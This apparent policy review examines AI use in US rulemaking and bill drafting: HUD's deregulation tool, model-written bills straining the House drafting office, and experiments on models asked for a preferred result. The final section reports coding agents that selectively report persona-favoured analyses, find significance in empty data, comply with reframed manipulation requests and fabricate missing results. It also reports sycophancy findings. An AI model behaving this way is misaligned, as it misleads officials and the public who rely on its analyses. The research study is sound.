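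The process formally included that control. Policy staff and lawyers both had to sign off on each section, reviewers could flag conflicts, and lawyers were to edit or rewrite the drafts. The spreadsheet would also have recorded who agreed to what, which is more than many agencies keep. An elected government is entitled to decide that old rules should go unless someone can defend them. But it should defend that policy openly, because a list made by presuming deletion is weak evidence that the deleted rules were unnecessary.

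### The promised savings in time

The HUD slides include a table of the average time lawyers would spend on each regulatory section.

| Step | Hours without the tool | Hours with the tool |
|---|---|---|
| Drafting the proposal | 10 | 0.5 |
| Analysing and answering more than 100,000 comments | 10 | 0.2 |
| Drafting the final rule | 10 | 0.5 |
| Total | 30 | 1.2 |

Cutting the time from 30 hours to 1.2 would save 96 percent and increase output 25-fold, but the same slide gives 93 percent and 15-fold. Those figures match a cut from 36 hours to 2.4, the totals Silver found in the July 2025 presentation. The 36 hours consist of 30 for lawyers and 6 for policy analysts, so the table probably covers only the lawyers. FedScoop gives 36 and 2.4 hours as the time needed to review comments, but they appear to cover the whole process. The July presentation also estimated that repealing 100,000 regulations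 would take 3.6 million hours, or 36 hours each.

On these figures, a lawyer would spend 12 minutes per section on comments. Jacobin's *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026) also reports that the tool could process more than 100,000 comments in under half an hour. A model might be able to read them that quickly, but a person could not check the result.

Silver was more surprised by DOGE's 36-hour baseline than by the promised saving. Writing the loan officer rule took seven lawyers and economists more than a year of nearly full-time work. A smaller team could repeal it, but Silver found 36 hours highly dubious because an agency must explain its change of course, analyse the economic effects and consider small businesses. A former Labor Department employee told FedScoop that analysing comments often took weeks, even for rules the department wanted out quickly.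 DOGE measured its savings against an unrealistic baseline, a common mistake in impact assessments.

### What the documents do not establish

The released documents do not show that HUD used SweetREX to issue or repeal any rule. *FedScoop*'s source could not tell from them or from the Federal Register whether it had, and HUD's public inventory of AI uses does not list the tool. A HUD spokesperson told the *Washington Post* in July 2025 that no decisions were final. Democracy Forward inferred the link between the tool and some of the spreadsheets, partly from the search terms that produced the documents.

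There is little direct evidence of how well the tool worked, and nobody has published an error rate. One HUD employee who tried it told Natanson and colleagues that it had sometimes wrongly flagged regulations as going beyond the statute because it had misread the law.

HUD withheld more than 100 other documents. According to Freedom of the Press Foundation, the agency claimed that prompts and "deliberative AI input" were privileged, and Democracy Forward has sued HUD, OPM and two other agencies for records. WIRED reports that one withheld file's name begins "GPT defined Econ Analysis approach" and another is called "RegulatoryAnalysisPrompt". The names suggest that the team was working on using a model for economic analysis, but the contents are unknown. One released slide, headed "Establishing a High Threshold for Compliance", shows only a reference to Exemption 5, the provision that lets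 agencies withhold internal deliberations. Without the full prompt, outsiders can't tell how strongly it steered the model towards deletion.

The work has apparently moved closer to the centre of government. Scott Langmack, who was on the DOGE team at HUD, is now executive director of deregulation AI at the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), according to a LinkedIn profile cited by *WIRED*. OMB includes OIRA, which reviews agencies' rules. If OMB also supplies agencies with a tool for repealing rules, it will be reviewing work that it helped to produce. Ascher notes that the Treasury has separately reported a tool that can identify regulations to rescind and draft the documents.

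### Sorting public comments

Agencies have much longer experience of using software on public comments. Cary Coglianese, who studies regulation at the University of Pennsylvania, recalled that contractors used to photocopy comments, cut them up and sort the pieces by hand. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), Coglianese said language-processing tools now sort comments quickly and rather effectively. A 2017 rule on payday lending drew more than 1.4 million comments, and Silver, who worked on it, remembers a large number of contractors helping to process them.

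Newer tools also classify commenters' positions. Lee reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses a language model to decide whether each commenter supports, opposes or is neutral about a proposed rule. These labels are a convenient summary, but they leave out the arguments, which an agency legally has to answer. An engineer might support the filter rule but point out that the specified filter catches fire at high temperatures. The label "supports" would be accurate, but an official relying on it could miss the fire risk.

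It is hard to tell whether a model's summary of public comments has left something out. Ascher suggests that agencies should not use a model where checking its output takes as much effort as doing the work, and thinks large comment files may be such a case, because someone may have to read every comment to be sure the summary is complete. Ascher proposes two tests that take less effort. An agency could run the model on an old rulemaking and compare its summary with the one staff wrote at the time, or pick out comments it knows to be significant and check whether the model found them. Both tests would measure how often the model misses something, but neither would prove that a particular summary was complete.

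Officials could also use these tools to ignore public comments deliberately. In 2025 DOGE staff asked ChatGPT to judge, in fewer than 120 characters, whether humanities grants involved diversity programmes. Jonathan Walter of the Leadership Conference on Civil and Human Rights told Government Executive that officials could just as easily discard every comment mentioning race or gender, though he gave no example of an agency doing so. Officials have long been able to do this with keyword searches, but a model could find unwelcome arguments however people phrased them.

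### The case for speed

Supporters have good reasons to want a faster process. Silver writes that rules can take a decade to develop and put into effect, and that regulators under any administration will want results sooner. Ascher expects the next administration to have a long list of tasks and fewer people to do them. Repealing a rule takes the same formal steps as making one. In 2025 one person involved in the deregulation effort complained to Natanson and colleagues that agencies lacked the staff and time to draft the notices required for repeal. The administration's job cuts had caused part of that shortage.

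McLaughlin and Scacchi's *Navigating the Web of Agency Authority with AI* argues that the accumulated rules, guidance and case law are more than any human brain can hold, while AI can search them in minutes. It cites a database that links every part of the federal code to the statute behind it. Some cleanup is uncontroversial, such as the health department's use of an AI tool in 2020, during President Trump's first term, to find archaic wording and references to defunct provisions. Americans for Prosperity Foundation's *Trump Administration Using AI to Speed Up Deregulatory Effort After Loper Bright* sees great potential in using AI to find rules that duplicate others or depart from statutes, but warns that a court could strike down a final rule over even a small, easily corrected error.

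It is easy to verify that a rule refers to an office that closed in 1995, but much harder to decide whether the rule fits the best reading of its statute, and people disagree about whether a model can do this. Reeve Bull, Virginia's regulatory director, suggests in a post on Notice & Comment, a blog on administrative law, telling a model to read the statute and the case law as an appeal judge would, but concedes that there is little case law after *Loper Bright*. The former Labor Department employee who spoke to *FedScoop* thinks a language model cannot make such reasoned judgements. Asking a model for the best arguments on both sides would be safer than asking for a verdict, because a lawyer can check an argument against the statute.

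Virginia had made large cuts to its regulations before using any AI. The George Washington University Regulatory Studies Center's *Regulatory Functions Most Amenable to AI-Driven Process Improvement* (2025) reports that Bull's office had cut regulatory requirements by 26.8 percent and guidance documents by about 11.5 million words, and that the office credited these cuts with saving Virginians about $1.2 billion a year. In July 2025 Bull announced a tool, built with a small startup, to look for further cuts. It compares Virginia's regulations with their statutes and with neighbouring states' rules, and identifies requirements that the law leaves optional.

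Bull argued that if a neighbour has looser rules and there are no complaints or evidence of harm, Virginia should review its own. That is a sensible way to choose which rules to review, provided the neighbouring state has measured the harm. Governments rarely evaluate rules after the fact, so a lack of evidence may only mean that nobody checked. Michael Mandel, an economist on the same panel, doubted that comparisons alone could show whether rules should be stricter or looser, and noted that there is little data on what detailed rules achieve. Both agreed that people should make the final decision. Bull also said that AI tools can struggle with words such as "may", which is a serious weakness in software meant to separate duties from choices.

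A bill in the U.S. Congress, the *Leveraging AI to Streamline the Code of Federal Regulations Act of 2025* (2025), would set a deadline for that human decision. If AI identified a rule as redundant or outdated, the rule would go to the agency responsible, whose staff would have 30 days to decide whether they agreed. That is ample time to review one obsolete cross-reference, but it would be very short if an agency received a thousand flagged rules at once.

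In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to use AI to help write laws and suggest amendments. The government said the system would link legislation to court rulings and public services and track the effects of laws on people and the economy. It expected the system to speed up lawmaking by up to 70 percent. Tracking the effects of laws would meet a real need, but the system would need a baseline to measure them against.

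## How legislatures have used models to draft bills

Legislators have used language models to write bills since at least 2023, first as demonstrations and increasingly in ordinary work. The best-documented problem is in the US House of Representatives, where people who work with the House's professional drafters say model-written bills are overwhelming those drafters.

### Disclosed cases

In November 2023 Ramiro Rosário, a city councillor in Porto Alegre, Brazil, revealed that ChatGPT had written an ordinance on stolen water meters that the council had already passed. *The Death of the Legal Author* (Rabanos and Spaić, 2026) reports that he entered a 49-word prompt and within seconds had a complete draft with justifications. Rosário did not tell the other councillors before the vote, and later said the proposal would never have reached one if he had. A 49-word prompt is too short to settle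 the details of an ordinance, so ChatGPT probably decided many of them.

Several US legislators have been more open about using language models. Massachusetts state senator Barry Finegold used ChatGPT in 2023 to help write a bill regulating systems like ChatGPT. A clause in the bill disclosed this and attributed any errors to "its human authors". In the same year, Congressman Ted Lieu introduced a resolution that ChatGPT had written, according to McQue's *Lawmakers are using AI to write laws. What could go wrong?* NPR's *A California lawmaker wants to stop AI from being used* (2026) lists three more cases: a New York bill on tenants' access to rental agreements, parts of a federal bill by Congressman Ro Khanna, and part of a 2024 Arizona bill on political deepfakes.

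These legislators chose to disclose their use of models, so the list is a poor guide to how common the practice is. The facts are less clear in a case from June 2026, when Representative Anna Paulina Luna posted apparent evidence that a staff member had used Claude to draft a bill. Gizmodo's *‘It’s Absolutely Terrifying’: AI Is Reportedly Slopping Up the Bills in Congress* reports that Luna first seemed to confirm that Claude had at least edited the bill, then replaced that post with one saying Claude had only written a summary.

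Some groups in Congress have built their own tools. In January 2026 the Republican Study Committee, a group of conservative House members, used a "Byrd Bot" to help write a plan for $1.6 trillion in spending and tax cuts, according to Bloomberg Government's *House Conservatives Use ‘Byrd Bot’ AI Tool to Craft Budget Plan* (2026). The tool drafts bills meant to comply with the Byrd Rule, which limits what the Senate can include in budget bills that need only a simple majority. Staff also use ordinary chatbots. One aide who relies on Claude for office work told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) that he was not sure what Congress permitted, although Congress had adopted AI guidance after a private meeting in 2024.

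### The strain on the House's drafting office

In August 2026 Politico reported that congressional staff and outside groups were using ChatGPT and Claude to write bills, and that the House Office of Legislative Counsel was struggling to correct them. According to Stan (2026), in *AI-drafted bills are swamping the House office that writes US laws*, the reporter interviewed eight current and former officials who have worked with the office. One person who has advised the office on AI, whom Politico did not name, said its lawyers spend "more time trying to fix AI-drafted legislation" than they would need to write it from scratch. Some later headlines presented this claim as an established fact.

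The office's own testimony is about its workload and staff. Warren Burke, who heads the office, gave figures to a House subcommittee in April 2025 (Burke, 2025, *Statement of Warren Burke, Legislative Counsel*) and testified again in March 2026.

| Statement | Who made it |
|---|---|
| Requests for bills rose 72 percent, from 3,271 in the first 60 days of the 2023–24 Congress to 5,623 in the first 60 days of the next | Burke, April 2025 |
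| The office prepared 30,494 bills in 2023–24, nearly three times the 10,564 that members introduced | Burke, April 2025 and March 2026 |
| The office had 78 attorneys in 2025, of whom 58 percent had less than ten years' service | Burke, March 2026, as reported by Stan |
| AI use is becoming routine in the House | Four unnamed congressional staffers |
| Fixing a model's bill takes longer than writing a new one | One unnamed adviser to the office |
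| Models miss distinctions such as that between a tax credit and a grant | Wade Ballou, who headed the office from 2016 to 2024 |

None of the official figures in the table separates model-written bills from the rest. Burke's 2025 statement did not attribute the rise in requests to AI, although Gizmodo placed the 72 percent figure directly under its headline about AI. Demand had already been growing for years. Ballou (2024) testified that the office's output rose from 24,524 drafts in 2017 to 29,821 in 2021 and 33,321 in 2023. About three-fifths of that increase came by 2021, before ChatGPT existed. Models may well have caused part of the jump in 2025, since they make it easy to produce something to send in, but these figures cannot show how much.

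The office would struggle to find time to correct badly written bills. It grew from 47 attorneys in 2018 to 73 in April 2025, while their average experience fell from 15.5 years to 12.1. Burke described a "training bottleneck", in which the lawyers who know an area of law best also have to train the new ones. Correcting a model's bill takes time away from both drafting and training.

The adviser's claim is plausible. A lawyer who starts from a member's request asks what the member wants and then writes the bill. A lawyer who starts from a finished bill still has to ask what the member wants, and also has to work out which provisions the member chose and which the model supplied. The office could test the claim by recording the hours its lawyers spend on each kind of request.

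One of the office's own remedies could let errors through. In 2025 Burke announced a "formatting only" track for clients who bring their own text and do not want legal review. This frees lawyers for other work, but a staff member could use it to have a model's bill formatted without any of the office's lawyers checking what the bill does. There is no public evidence that anyone has used it this way.

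### Kinds of drafting error

Every term in a statute has to be consistent with the rest of the act and with existing law. Bussing, Howard and Lerner (2024) quote a description of legislative language as requiring "precision and internal coherence rarely met outside the language of formal logic". Most of the errors that drafters describe in model-written bills are small failures of precision or coherence.

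Some problems come from undefined terms. Ballou's example was whether money should be a tax credit, a deduction, an exclusion or a grant. Suppose a bill promises families "$1,000 in help" with heating costs. A credit takes $1,000 off the tax a family owes. A deduction takes $1,000 off its taxable income, which saves $220 if the family pays tax at 22 percent. An exclusion leaves money the family receives for heating, perhaps from an employer, out of its taxable income. A family that owes no income tax would get the full $1,000 from a grant, but nothing from a deduction, and nothing from a credit unless the bill makes it refundable. A current model can explain these differences when asked, but if an official asks only for "help", the model may choose one of the four itself.

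Engadget's *AI-generated bills are reportedly causing problems in the Capitol* says that a lawyer who had worked with the office told Politico that models also cite earlier statutes incorrectly. US bills often amend an existing act by striking words from one paragraph and inserting others, so a wrong number can change the wrong provision. Software can easily catch a reference to a section that does not exist, but a reference to a real section on a different subject is harder to catch.

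A clause can also be correct on its own but conflict with existing law. Legislators save words by having a special law, such as one on consumer protection, incorporate parts of a more general law, with exceptions. Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, note that one special law may refer to several general laws or to another special law, and that AI has difficulty following these layers of references. They were writing about judges, but a drafter has to follow the same references before adding a new one.

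The last kind of error changes who is covered. Engadget reports that models sometimes define "state" as only the 50 states, which would exclude the District of Columbia and tribal nations from federal programmes. Suppose the Clean Air Act required factories to fit the chimney filters, and a member of Congress wanted to help them pay. A model might write this new section for the act:

> (a) The Administrator shall make grants to States to help factories install chimney filters.
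>
> (b) In this section, the term "State" means each of the 50 States.

Subsection (b) has a flaw, though it looks carefully drafted. Its definition of "State" would override, for this section, the Clean Air Act's existing definition, which includes the District of Columbia, Puerto Rico and other territories. A factory in Puerto Rico would still have to fit the filter but could not get help through the grants. Deleting subsection (b) would bring the territories back in but would not clearly include tribal nations, which the act deals with separately, so counsel would need to ask the member about them.

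Better models should produce fewer wrong citations, especially if they can search current law. Somebody still has to specify whether the member wanted to include Puerto Rico, so this sort of error will persist as long as officials ask for a finished bill in one step.

### Tests of models on drafting and related tasks

Researchers have tested models more often on tasks close to drafting than on drafting itself. George Mason University's *The Potential Role of AI in Legislative Research and Drafting* (2026) describes an experiment in which Richard Beutel and Art Nicewick used ChatGPT and Grok to analyse the FoRGED Act, a Senate bill to overhaul how the Defense Department buys equipment, and to suggest improvements. An expert panel, which included members of the Senate Armed Services Committee, found the summaries and comparisons helpful. The models were less good at assessing how different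 interests would react, and could not always explain the gaps in their information. The panel also worried that staff would come to prefer small adjustments to bold reforms, because models are good at refining what already exists. The panel's informed opinions do not measure how often the models were wrong.

In *Can AI agents make law?* (2026), agents from six families of models proposed constitutional provisions, and each family produced a different mix of clauses. Few provisions considered humans, and most of those came from two of the models. The paper describes the drafts as promising material for human drafters to refine. The differences suggest that when a legislator leaves the content of a draft open, the choice of model partly determines it.

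Other tests give scores.

- **Comparing statutes.** Hariri and Ho's *AI for Statutory Simplification* (2025) used tables in which US Labor Department lawyers compare the states' unemployment insurance laws on 101 points. The best models scored below 70 percent, even with a system that retrieved the relevant law, according to Afane et al. (2026). The measure, called F1, combines how many of the right answers a model finds with how many of its answers are right. A model that missed three in ten and was wrong on three in ten of those it gave would score 70 percent.
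- **Finding faults.** The best model from mid-2025 found 10 percent of the faults that lawyers had planted in legislation, according to Sadler and Sherburn (2025), in *Legal Zero-Days*.
- **Summarising bills.** Fewer than 3 percent of 3,000 AI-written summaries met the accuracy standards of the Congressional Research Service, which provides Congress with research, Legis1 reports from a June 2026 hearing. One wrong detail might be enough to fail, so the other 97 percent were not necessarily useless.
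- **Citing the law.** In *LLM-as-a-Judge is Bad* (2025), models wrote judgments for a Polish legal exam. All of them got zero points for the legal provisions they used, which included statutes that do not exist, but the examiners praised their style.
- **Drafting contracts.** The best AI tool produced reliable drafts 73.3 percent of the time, against 70 percent for the best lawyer and 56.7 percent for lawyers overall, according to LawNext (2025).

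The contract result is the most favourable, but it comes from only 30 tasks. If the best tool and the best lawyer each attempted all of them, their scores differed by one contract. A contract also binds only the parties who sign it and depends less on the wording of other documents than a bill does. The Polish result is a particular concern for legislative counsel, because good style makes a wrong citation harder to notice.

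Most of these scores come from 2025 models. Current models are much more capable, so the scores may no longer apply. None of the tests gave a model and a professional drafter the same request and had other lawyers mark both bills without knowing who wrote which. The regulation scholar Cary Coglianese suggested a related test to McQue, which would compare how well trained people and models find errors in the same draft legislation.

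### Why bills escape the checks that rules face

Most bills in Congress get no cost-benefit analysis. The presidential orders that require one apply to executive agencies, and a president cannot impose them on Congress. Assessing every bill would also be wasteful, because members introduced 10,564 in 2023–24 and fewer than 300 became law. Legislators can argue that voters elected them to weigh costs against benefits.

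A bill may get an estimate from the Congressional Budget Office (CBO). The law requires one for nearly every bill that a full committee approves (CBO, 2026), and it mainly covers the federal budget. The office also identifies large costs that a bill would impose on states or businesses, but it does not compare them with the public benefits. If Congress itself ordered factories to fit the chimney filters, the estimate might show almost no effect on the federal budget, because the factories would pay the 100 million. Nobody would have to calculate what the cleaner air was worth or consider a cheaper option.

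A cost estimate can miss an error in a definition. If Congress set aside $500 million for the filter grants, the estimate would be $500 million whether or not Puerto Rico qualified. If an agency had written the same definition in a proposed rule, Puerto Rico's government could have objected during the comment period, and a court could have asked why the agency had left it out. Once the definition is in a statute, an agency has to follow it, even if its own analysis shows that a different one would work better.

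Late changes get even less attention. Burke cites the 2025 defence bill, which was 1,008 pages long when it left committee. Members filed more than 1,387 amendments, the House agreed to 338, and the bill it passed was 1,484 pages long. Models make amendments easier to write, but members have no more time to read them.

A model could supply some of the missing analysis. The Committee on House Administration has praised a tool built by Representative Keith Self's office that summarises bills, recommends tactics for the House floor and drafts a regulatory impact statement, for less than a dollar in total. At that price, every bill could have an impact statement. But a statement produced so cheaply is unlikely to rest on new evidence about costs or benefits, and an office that writes one for its own bill has reason to want a favourable answer. Monique Priestley, a Vermont legislator who regularly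 uses language models, told McQue that legislators often look for support for something they already want to pass, and that chatbots tend to validate their users' opinions.

### The case for using models

Legislators did not write most of their own bills even before language models. Staff draft many of them, and interest groups supply others, including the thousands of state bills that legislators copied from model bills. Ryan Calo, a law professor at the University of Washington, told McQue that 20-year-old interns write a lot of legislation and that AI might do better than some of them. More senior staff and then the members review these drafts, which gives them several chances to catch a mistake. Coglianese told NPR that AI could reduce human errors and prejudices in lawmaking.

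This is a good answer to anyone who compares models with an ideal drafter, but it is less reassuring about the number of bills models could produce. An intern can write only so many bills, and can be asked why a definition leaves out Puerto Rico. The later checks also work only if somebody does them. Priestley said policy staff were worried that lobbyists would use models to write amendments and give them directly to a committee, bypassing legislative counsel, though she knew of no case. Staff who let a model write a bill may also know less about it when they have to answer questions.

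Models are more clearly useful for comparing laws. Labor Department lawyers need six months to compare the states' unemployment laws, and a model could prepare a first version much sooner, provided lawyers checked it. Priestley used models to see how other states protect the data they hold. That led her to a California law, then to the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and finally to a Vermont bill based on the California law. She could read the California law itself and consult people who knew it.

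Software can also look for conflicts before a bill becomes law. *LLM-Assisted Formalization Enables Deterministic Detection of Statutory Inconsistency* (2025) combined GPT-4o and GPT-5 with a logic program to detect a known inconsistency in the US tax code. The program applies logical rules the same way every time, but the translation of legal language into those rules can still be wrong. The paper leaves the search for unknown inconsistencies to future work and suggests that such a system could eventually warn legislative counsel of conflicts as they write.

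*From Parliamentary Rhetoric to Enacted Law* (2026), a Greek project, uses a model to flag vague terms, contradictions and circular references in legislation. Experts have not yet checked its results, but according to the paper, the model sometimes treats standard legal phrases as vague, may mistake a delayed starting date for a contradiction, and will probably miss circular references between two documents. A lawyer can dismiss a false alarm in a few minutes, but a missed conflict could become law, so these tools are safer as an extra check than as a replacement for existing ones.

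The House's Comparative Print Suite shows how a bill would change current law, and returns an error when it cannot tell where a change belongs. A chatbot asked to make the same change will usually produce something, even if it has not found the right place. Roll Call (2019) shows that the House clerk's office was developing software to compare bills with existing law years before ChatGPT, and that legislative counsel were already using it and checking its output. Engadget nevertheless presents the tool as part of a response to AI-written bills.

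How legislators use a model may matter more than whether they use one. TaxProf Blog's *AI Slop Floods Legislative Counsel After Decades of Declining Congressional Capacity* (2026) points out that Congress began to weaken its drafting process long before AI. For much of the postwar period, tax bills could begin with a discussion of policy alone. Ward Hussey, the House's main tax drafter, then questioned staff about consequences and alternatives before writing the text. In the mid-1990s the House tax committee began requiring legislative language before it debated a bill, so the text could be written before anyone had settled the policy.

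Asking a chatbot for a finished bill takes this change further. TaxProf Blog suggests using models in a back-and-forth process instead, to recover some of what Hussey's questioning achieved. For the filter grants, a model could first ask the member's staff which places should qualify, whether a factory that has already bought a filter can claim, and what happens if the money runs out. Staff could then send their answers to legislative counsel, with or without a draft.

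## Experiments on models asked for a preferred result

Officials and legislators often want support for something they have already decided to do, and researchers have begun to test how readily language models supply it. In these experiments, a model receives data, a question and a hint or instruction about the preferred answer. Models tended to refuse openly improper requests for a result but were easier to lead when the request sounded like ordinary analysis. None of the experiments used an actual impact assessment, but they are the closest controlled evidence on whether models would mass-produce justifications for decisions already made.

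Language models are known to be sycophantic. Sharma, Tong and Korbak (2023) found that AI assistants often wrongly admitted mistakes when a user questioned them, gave biased feedback and repeated users' errors. The researchers traced this partly to training on human ratings, which sometimes reward agreement over accuracy. Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, point out that researchers use "sycophancy" for anything from accepting a false claim to excessive praise. An impact assessment can be slanted without either, because every number in it can be correct.

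### How politics affected human researchers

Two of the main experiments reuse data from a study of human researchers. In that study, published by Nate Breznau and colleagues in 2022, 73 teams used the same survey data to test whether immigration reduces public support for social policies. The teams' estimates ranged from strongly negative to strongly positive. Before starting, the researchers had said whether they wanted immigration laws to be tougher or more relaxed.

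In *Ideological bias in the production of research findings*, Borjas and Breznau (2026) reanalysed 1,253 estimates from 71 of these teams. A positive estimate means that immigration increases support for social policies. The average estimate was 0.014 for pro-immigration teams, −0.008 for moderate teams and −0.019 for anti-immigration teams. These differences are small, but the gap between the pro- and anti-immigration teams grew to 0.085 (standard error 0.031) when they adjusted for the teams' academic disciplines, skills and experience. Adjusting for discipline caused most of the increase, so the estimated effect of politics depends heavily on whether that adjustment is right.

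The 2022 study had concluded that researchers' characteristics did not explain their results. Borjas and Breznau say it missed the effect of politics because it compared teams that had made similar choices of method, and politics influenced the estimates through those choices. Five of those choices accounted for about two-thirds of the gap. Other researchers in the experiment scored the methods without knowing which teams had used them, and gave lower scores to the teams at both political extremes than to the moderates.

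### Agents with a political belief

Miao, Pritchard and Zou (2026), in *The Agentic Garden of Forking Paths*, gave the same question and survey data to coding agents, which are language models that can open files, write and run programs, and revise their work unaided. The agents ran on Anthropic's Claude Code with the Sonnet 4.6 model. Each agent received an instruction to analyse the data rigorously and a persona, which was a short paragraph stating a pro- or anti-immigration belief. It ran ten rounds of ten analyses and chose one of the 100 to report. Miao and colleagues repeated this for three other questions, on coffee and health, social media and teenagers' mental health, and gut bacteria and body weight. They assigned 20 agents to each of two opposing personas on each of the four questions and collected 160 reports.

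On immigration, the two groups of agents differed by 0.020 on average. That is 72 percent of the 0.028 gap between the human teams on each side, which Miao and colleagues took from 42 teams with a stated position, but only about a quarter of Borjas and Breznau's adjusted gap of 0.085. The agents' results also looked much more certain than the humans'. Their gap in Z statistics, which divide an estimate by its standard error, was nearly nine times the human one.

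Opposing personas also reached different conclusions on the other three questions. As a check, Miao and colleagues shuffled the immigration data so that immigration had no relation to people's attitudes. The two groups' results still differed by 0.008, which could only have come from their choice of analysis.

In the logs, opposing agents got nearly identical results in the first round. They then tried different methods, and at the end they tended to report an analysis whose result was closer to their persona's belief than the average result of their last round. For example, pro-immigration agents more often measured immigration by new arrivals, which tended to give positive results, while anti-immigration agents more often counted the immigrants already living in a country, which tended to give negative ones.

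In one case, two agents with opposing personas found almost the same negative relationship. The anti-immigration agent treated it as a consistent finding. The pro-immigration agent adjusted for differences between countries, on the grounds that they might have distorted the result. Either response is defensible, but an analyst who looks for errors only in unwelcome results will tend to reach the conclusion they prefer.

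Most of the reports passed review. An AI reviewer found no major methodological error in 137 of the 160, and Miao and colleagues based their results on those. They also asked people with PhD-level statistical training to review 40 reports, and a majority of reviewers passed 31 of them. These reviewers agreed with one another only weakly, which makes a pass less reassuring. They read summaries about as detailed as a published paper, so they couldn't see the 99 analyses each agent had left out. A scrutiny body that receives only a finished assessment wouldn't see the omitted analyses either.

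### Agents told to find support

Alizadeh, Gilardi and colleagues (2026), in *AI Coding Agents in Social Science*, also tested agents on the immigration question, but found that a stated belief made little difference. They gave three requests to Claude Code (with Opus 4.7) and OpenAI's Codex (with GPT-5.5), running each agent 20 times per request. The first request was neutral, and the second stated an anti-immigration belief. The third told the agent to try several defensible methods and choose the results that best supported the hypothesis that immigration reduces support for social policies.

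| Request | Claude Code runs that supported the hypothesis | Codex runs that supported the hypothesis |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 of 20 | 3 of 20 |
| Stated anti-immigration belief | 5 of 20 | 4 of 20 |
| Told to choose supporting results | 18 of 20 | 5 of 20 |

With the stated belief, both agents' average estimates moved only from −0.008 to −0.007. The changes in their conclusions were small enough to be due to chance.

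The studies may disagree partly because they measured different things. Miao and colleagues required each agent to report a single analysis, while Alizadeh and colleagues averaged all the analyses in a run, which would hide selective reporting. This can't be the whole explanation, since the agents' analyses in the first study had already diverged before they chose which one to report. The studies also used different models, and nobody has tested which difference mattered. It is therefore uncertain how much an official would influence an analysis just by mentioning that the minister favours a rule.

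The instruction to choose supporting results had a much larger effect on Claude Code, but mainly on its written conclusions. The share of runs in which it declared the hypothesis supported rose from 10 to 90 percent, while the share of its estimates that were negative and statistically significant (unlikely to arise by chance alone) rose only from 18.7 to 26.0 percent. Codex barely changed on either measure.

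Alizadeh and colleagues found that Claude Code mostly did this by avoiding a clear test. With the neutral request, 10 of its 20 conclusions cited a rule set in advance for what would count as support, such as at least four of six estimates being negative and significant. With the slanted request, only 2 did. Twelve of the slanted runs had no such rule in their plans, and at least 10 of those declared support.

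An impact assessment could go wrong in the same way, with sound calculations but a summary that describes the rule as clearly worthwhile when the results don't support that. Redoing the arithmetic would not reveal the problem, and a minister might read only the summary.

Bertran, Fogliato and Wu (2026), in *Many AI Analysts, One Dataset*, ran a larger experiment with 4,946 runs. AI agents analysed three datasets to test whether football referees give more red cards to players with darker skin, whether AI speeds up programmers, and whether television news is linked to how closely people's ideology matches their policy views. The agents used Claude Sonnet 4.5, Claude Haiku 4.5 and two of Alibaba's Qwen models. Each agent had one of five personas. One was neutral about the hypothesis, one sceptical and one optimistic, and the other two encouraged the agent to look for support, one of them aggressively.

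Agents encouraged most strongly to find support declared the hypothesis supported more often than sceptical agents did, by 34 percentage points for television news and 66 for programmers. The difference between optimistic and sceptical agents was modest by comparison. Bertran and colleagues had told every agent exactly which quantity to estimate, so the agents could not get these results by changing the question.

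Claude Sonnet 4.5 also audited every run, with access to the full record of the agent's work. It rejected 21 to 23 percent of runs with the first three personas and 53 to 57 percent of runs in which the agent was encouraged to find support. Removing the rejected runs narrowed the gap between personas but did not close it, so auditing the full record is useful but not sufficient. The auditor was one of the models under test, so it may have been prone to some of the same errors as the agents.

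### Significant results from empty data

Newer models have the same weakness. Gunsilius, Van Dijcke and Wüthrich (2026), in *Inference After Coding Agents*, created datasets in which nothing had any effect, so a test chosen in advance at the 5 percent level should give a significant result about 5 percent of the time. They asked agents for one compelling finding. Claude Opus 5.5 reported a significant result 54 percent of the time and GPT-6.1-Sol 88 percent. The highest rate among the four models was 98 percent. Some agents tried to correct for having run many tests, but this did not solve the problem because they had also used the data to decide which tests to count.

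Gunsilius and colleagues propose a correction that would be impractical with human analysts. They run the agent again and again on random parts of the data and record how often it chooses the same analysis. The corrected figure is:

corrected p-value = reported p-value × λ

The p-value is the chance of getting a result at least as strong if there were no effect. λ is the probability that the agent chooses this analysis when the data make it look at least as favourable as it originally did, divided by its overall probability of choosing that analysis. If the agent picks an analysis 60 percent of the time when it looks that favourable and 30 percent of the time overall, λ is 2. Multiplying a reported p-value of 0.04 by 2 gives 0.08, which is not significant at the 5 percent level.

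In simulations, the correction brought the rate of false findings close to 5 percent. With the immigration data, GPT-6-Luna chose an analysis 2.42 times as often when its result was significant, although the model had explicitly tried to limit its search. The correction assumes that the agent's instructions do not depend on the data, so it would not cover an official who rewrites the prompt after a disappointing result and tries again.

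### Refusals and their limits

Asher and colleagues (2026) ran 640 sessions to test whether two coding agents, Claude Code and Codex, would manipulate statistics on request. They gave the agents data from four published political science studies that had found little or no effect, and varied how they described the research and how hard they pressed for a significant result. According to the summary in *Reporting Under Pressure* (Balani and Panda, 2026), both agents kept their estimates stable under ordinary instructions and refused direct requests for significant results as scientific misconduct.

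The agents stopped refusing when Asher and colleagues presented the same search as part of reporting uncertainty. They then systematically tried many methods and produced inflated results. Results were more inflated for studies whose design left more choices open.

This limit is hard to remove, because analysts should try different methods and assumptions. A good assessment of the filter rule tests several discount rates, and a manipulated one may start with the same calculations. The difference is whether the official reports all the results or only the most favorable one, and a model asked to run the calculations may have no information about which the official will do.

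Scientific American's *Hey ChatGPT, write me a fictional paper* describes a test of 13 models on requests ranging from naive curiosity to deliberate academic fraud. Resistance varied by model. Few officials would need to request anything as blatant as fraud to get the result they prefer. "Set out the strongest case for this rule" is an ordinary request in government, and a model that refused it would be of little use.

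Pressure can also lead agents to invent missing results. In *AI Coding Agents Can Reproduce Social Science Findings* (2026), researchers asked Claude Code and Codex to repeat published analyses and nudged them towards the published answer. The nudging did not lower accuracy overall, and Codex's accuracy rose from 62.1 to 74.1 percent of tasks. But when the materials were insufficient to complete an analysis, both agents correctly said so under neutral instructions, whereas when nudged they fabricated plausible results, filling the gaps with numbers from the published paper.

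### Requests to find fault

Balani and Panda tested the effect of pressure towards both critical and positive readings by giving a model summaries of four sets of results. One showed a real effect, one showed an apparent effect that had another cause, one gave convincing evidence of no effect, and one came from a study too small to tell. They paired each summary with each of four requests, which asked for a neutral reading, an honest one, a harshly critical one or the strongest positive case. They collected 30 answers for each combination, 480 in total, and another language model scored them.

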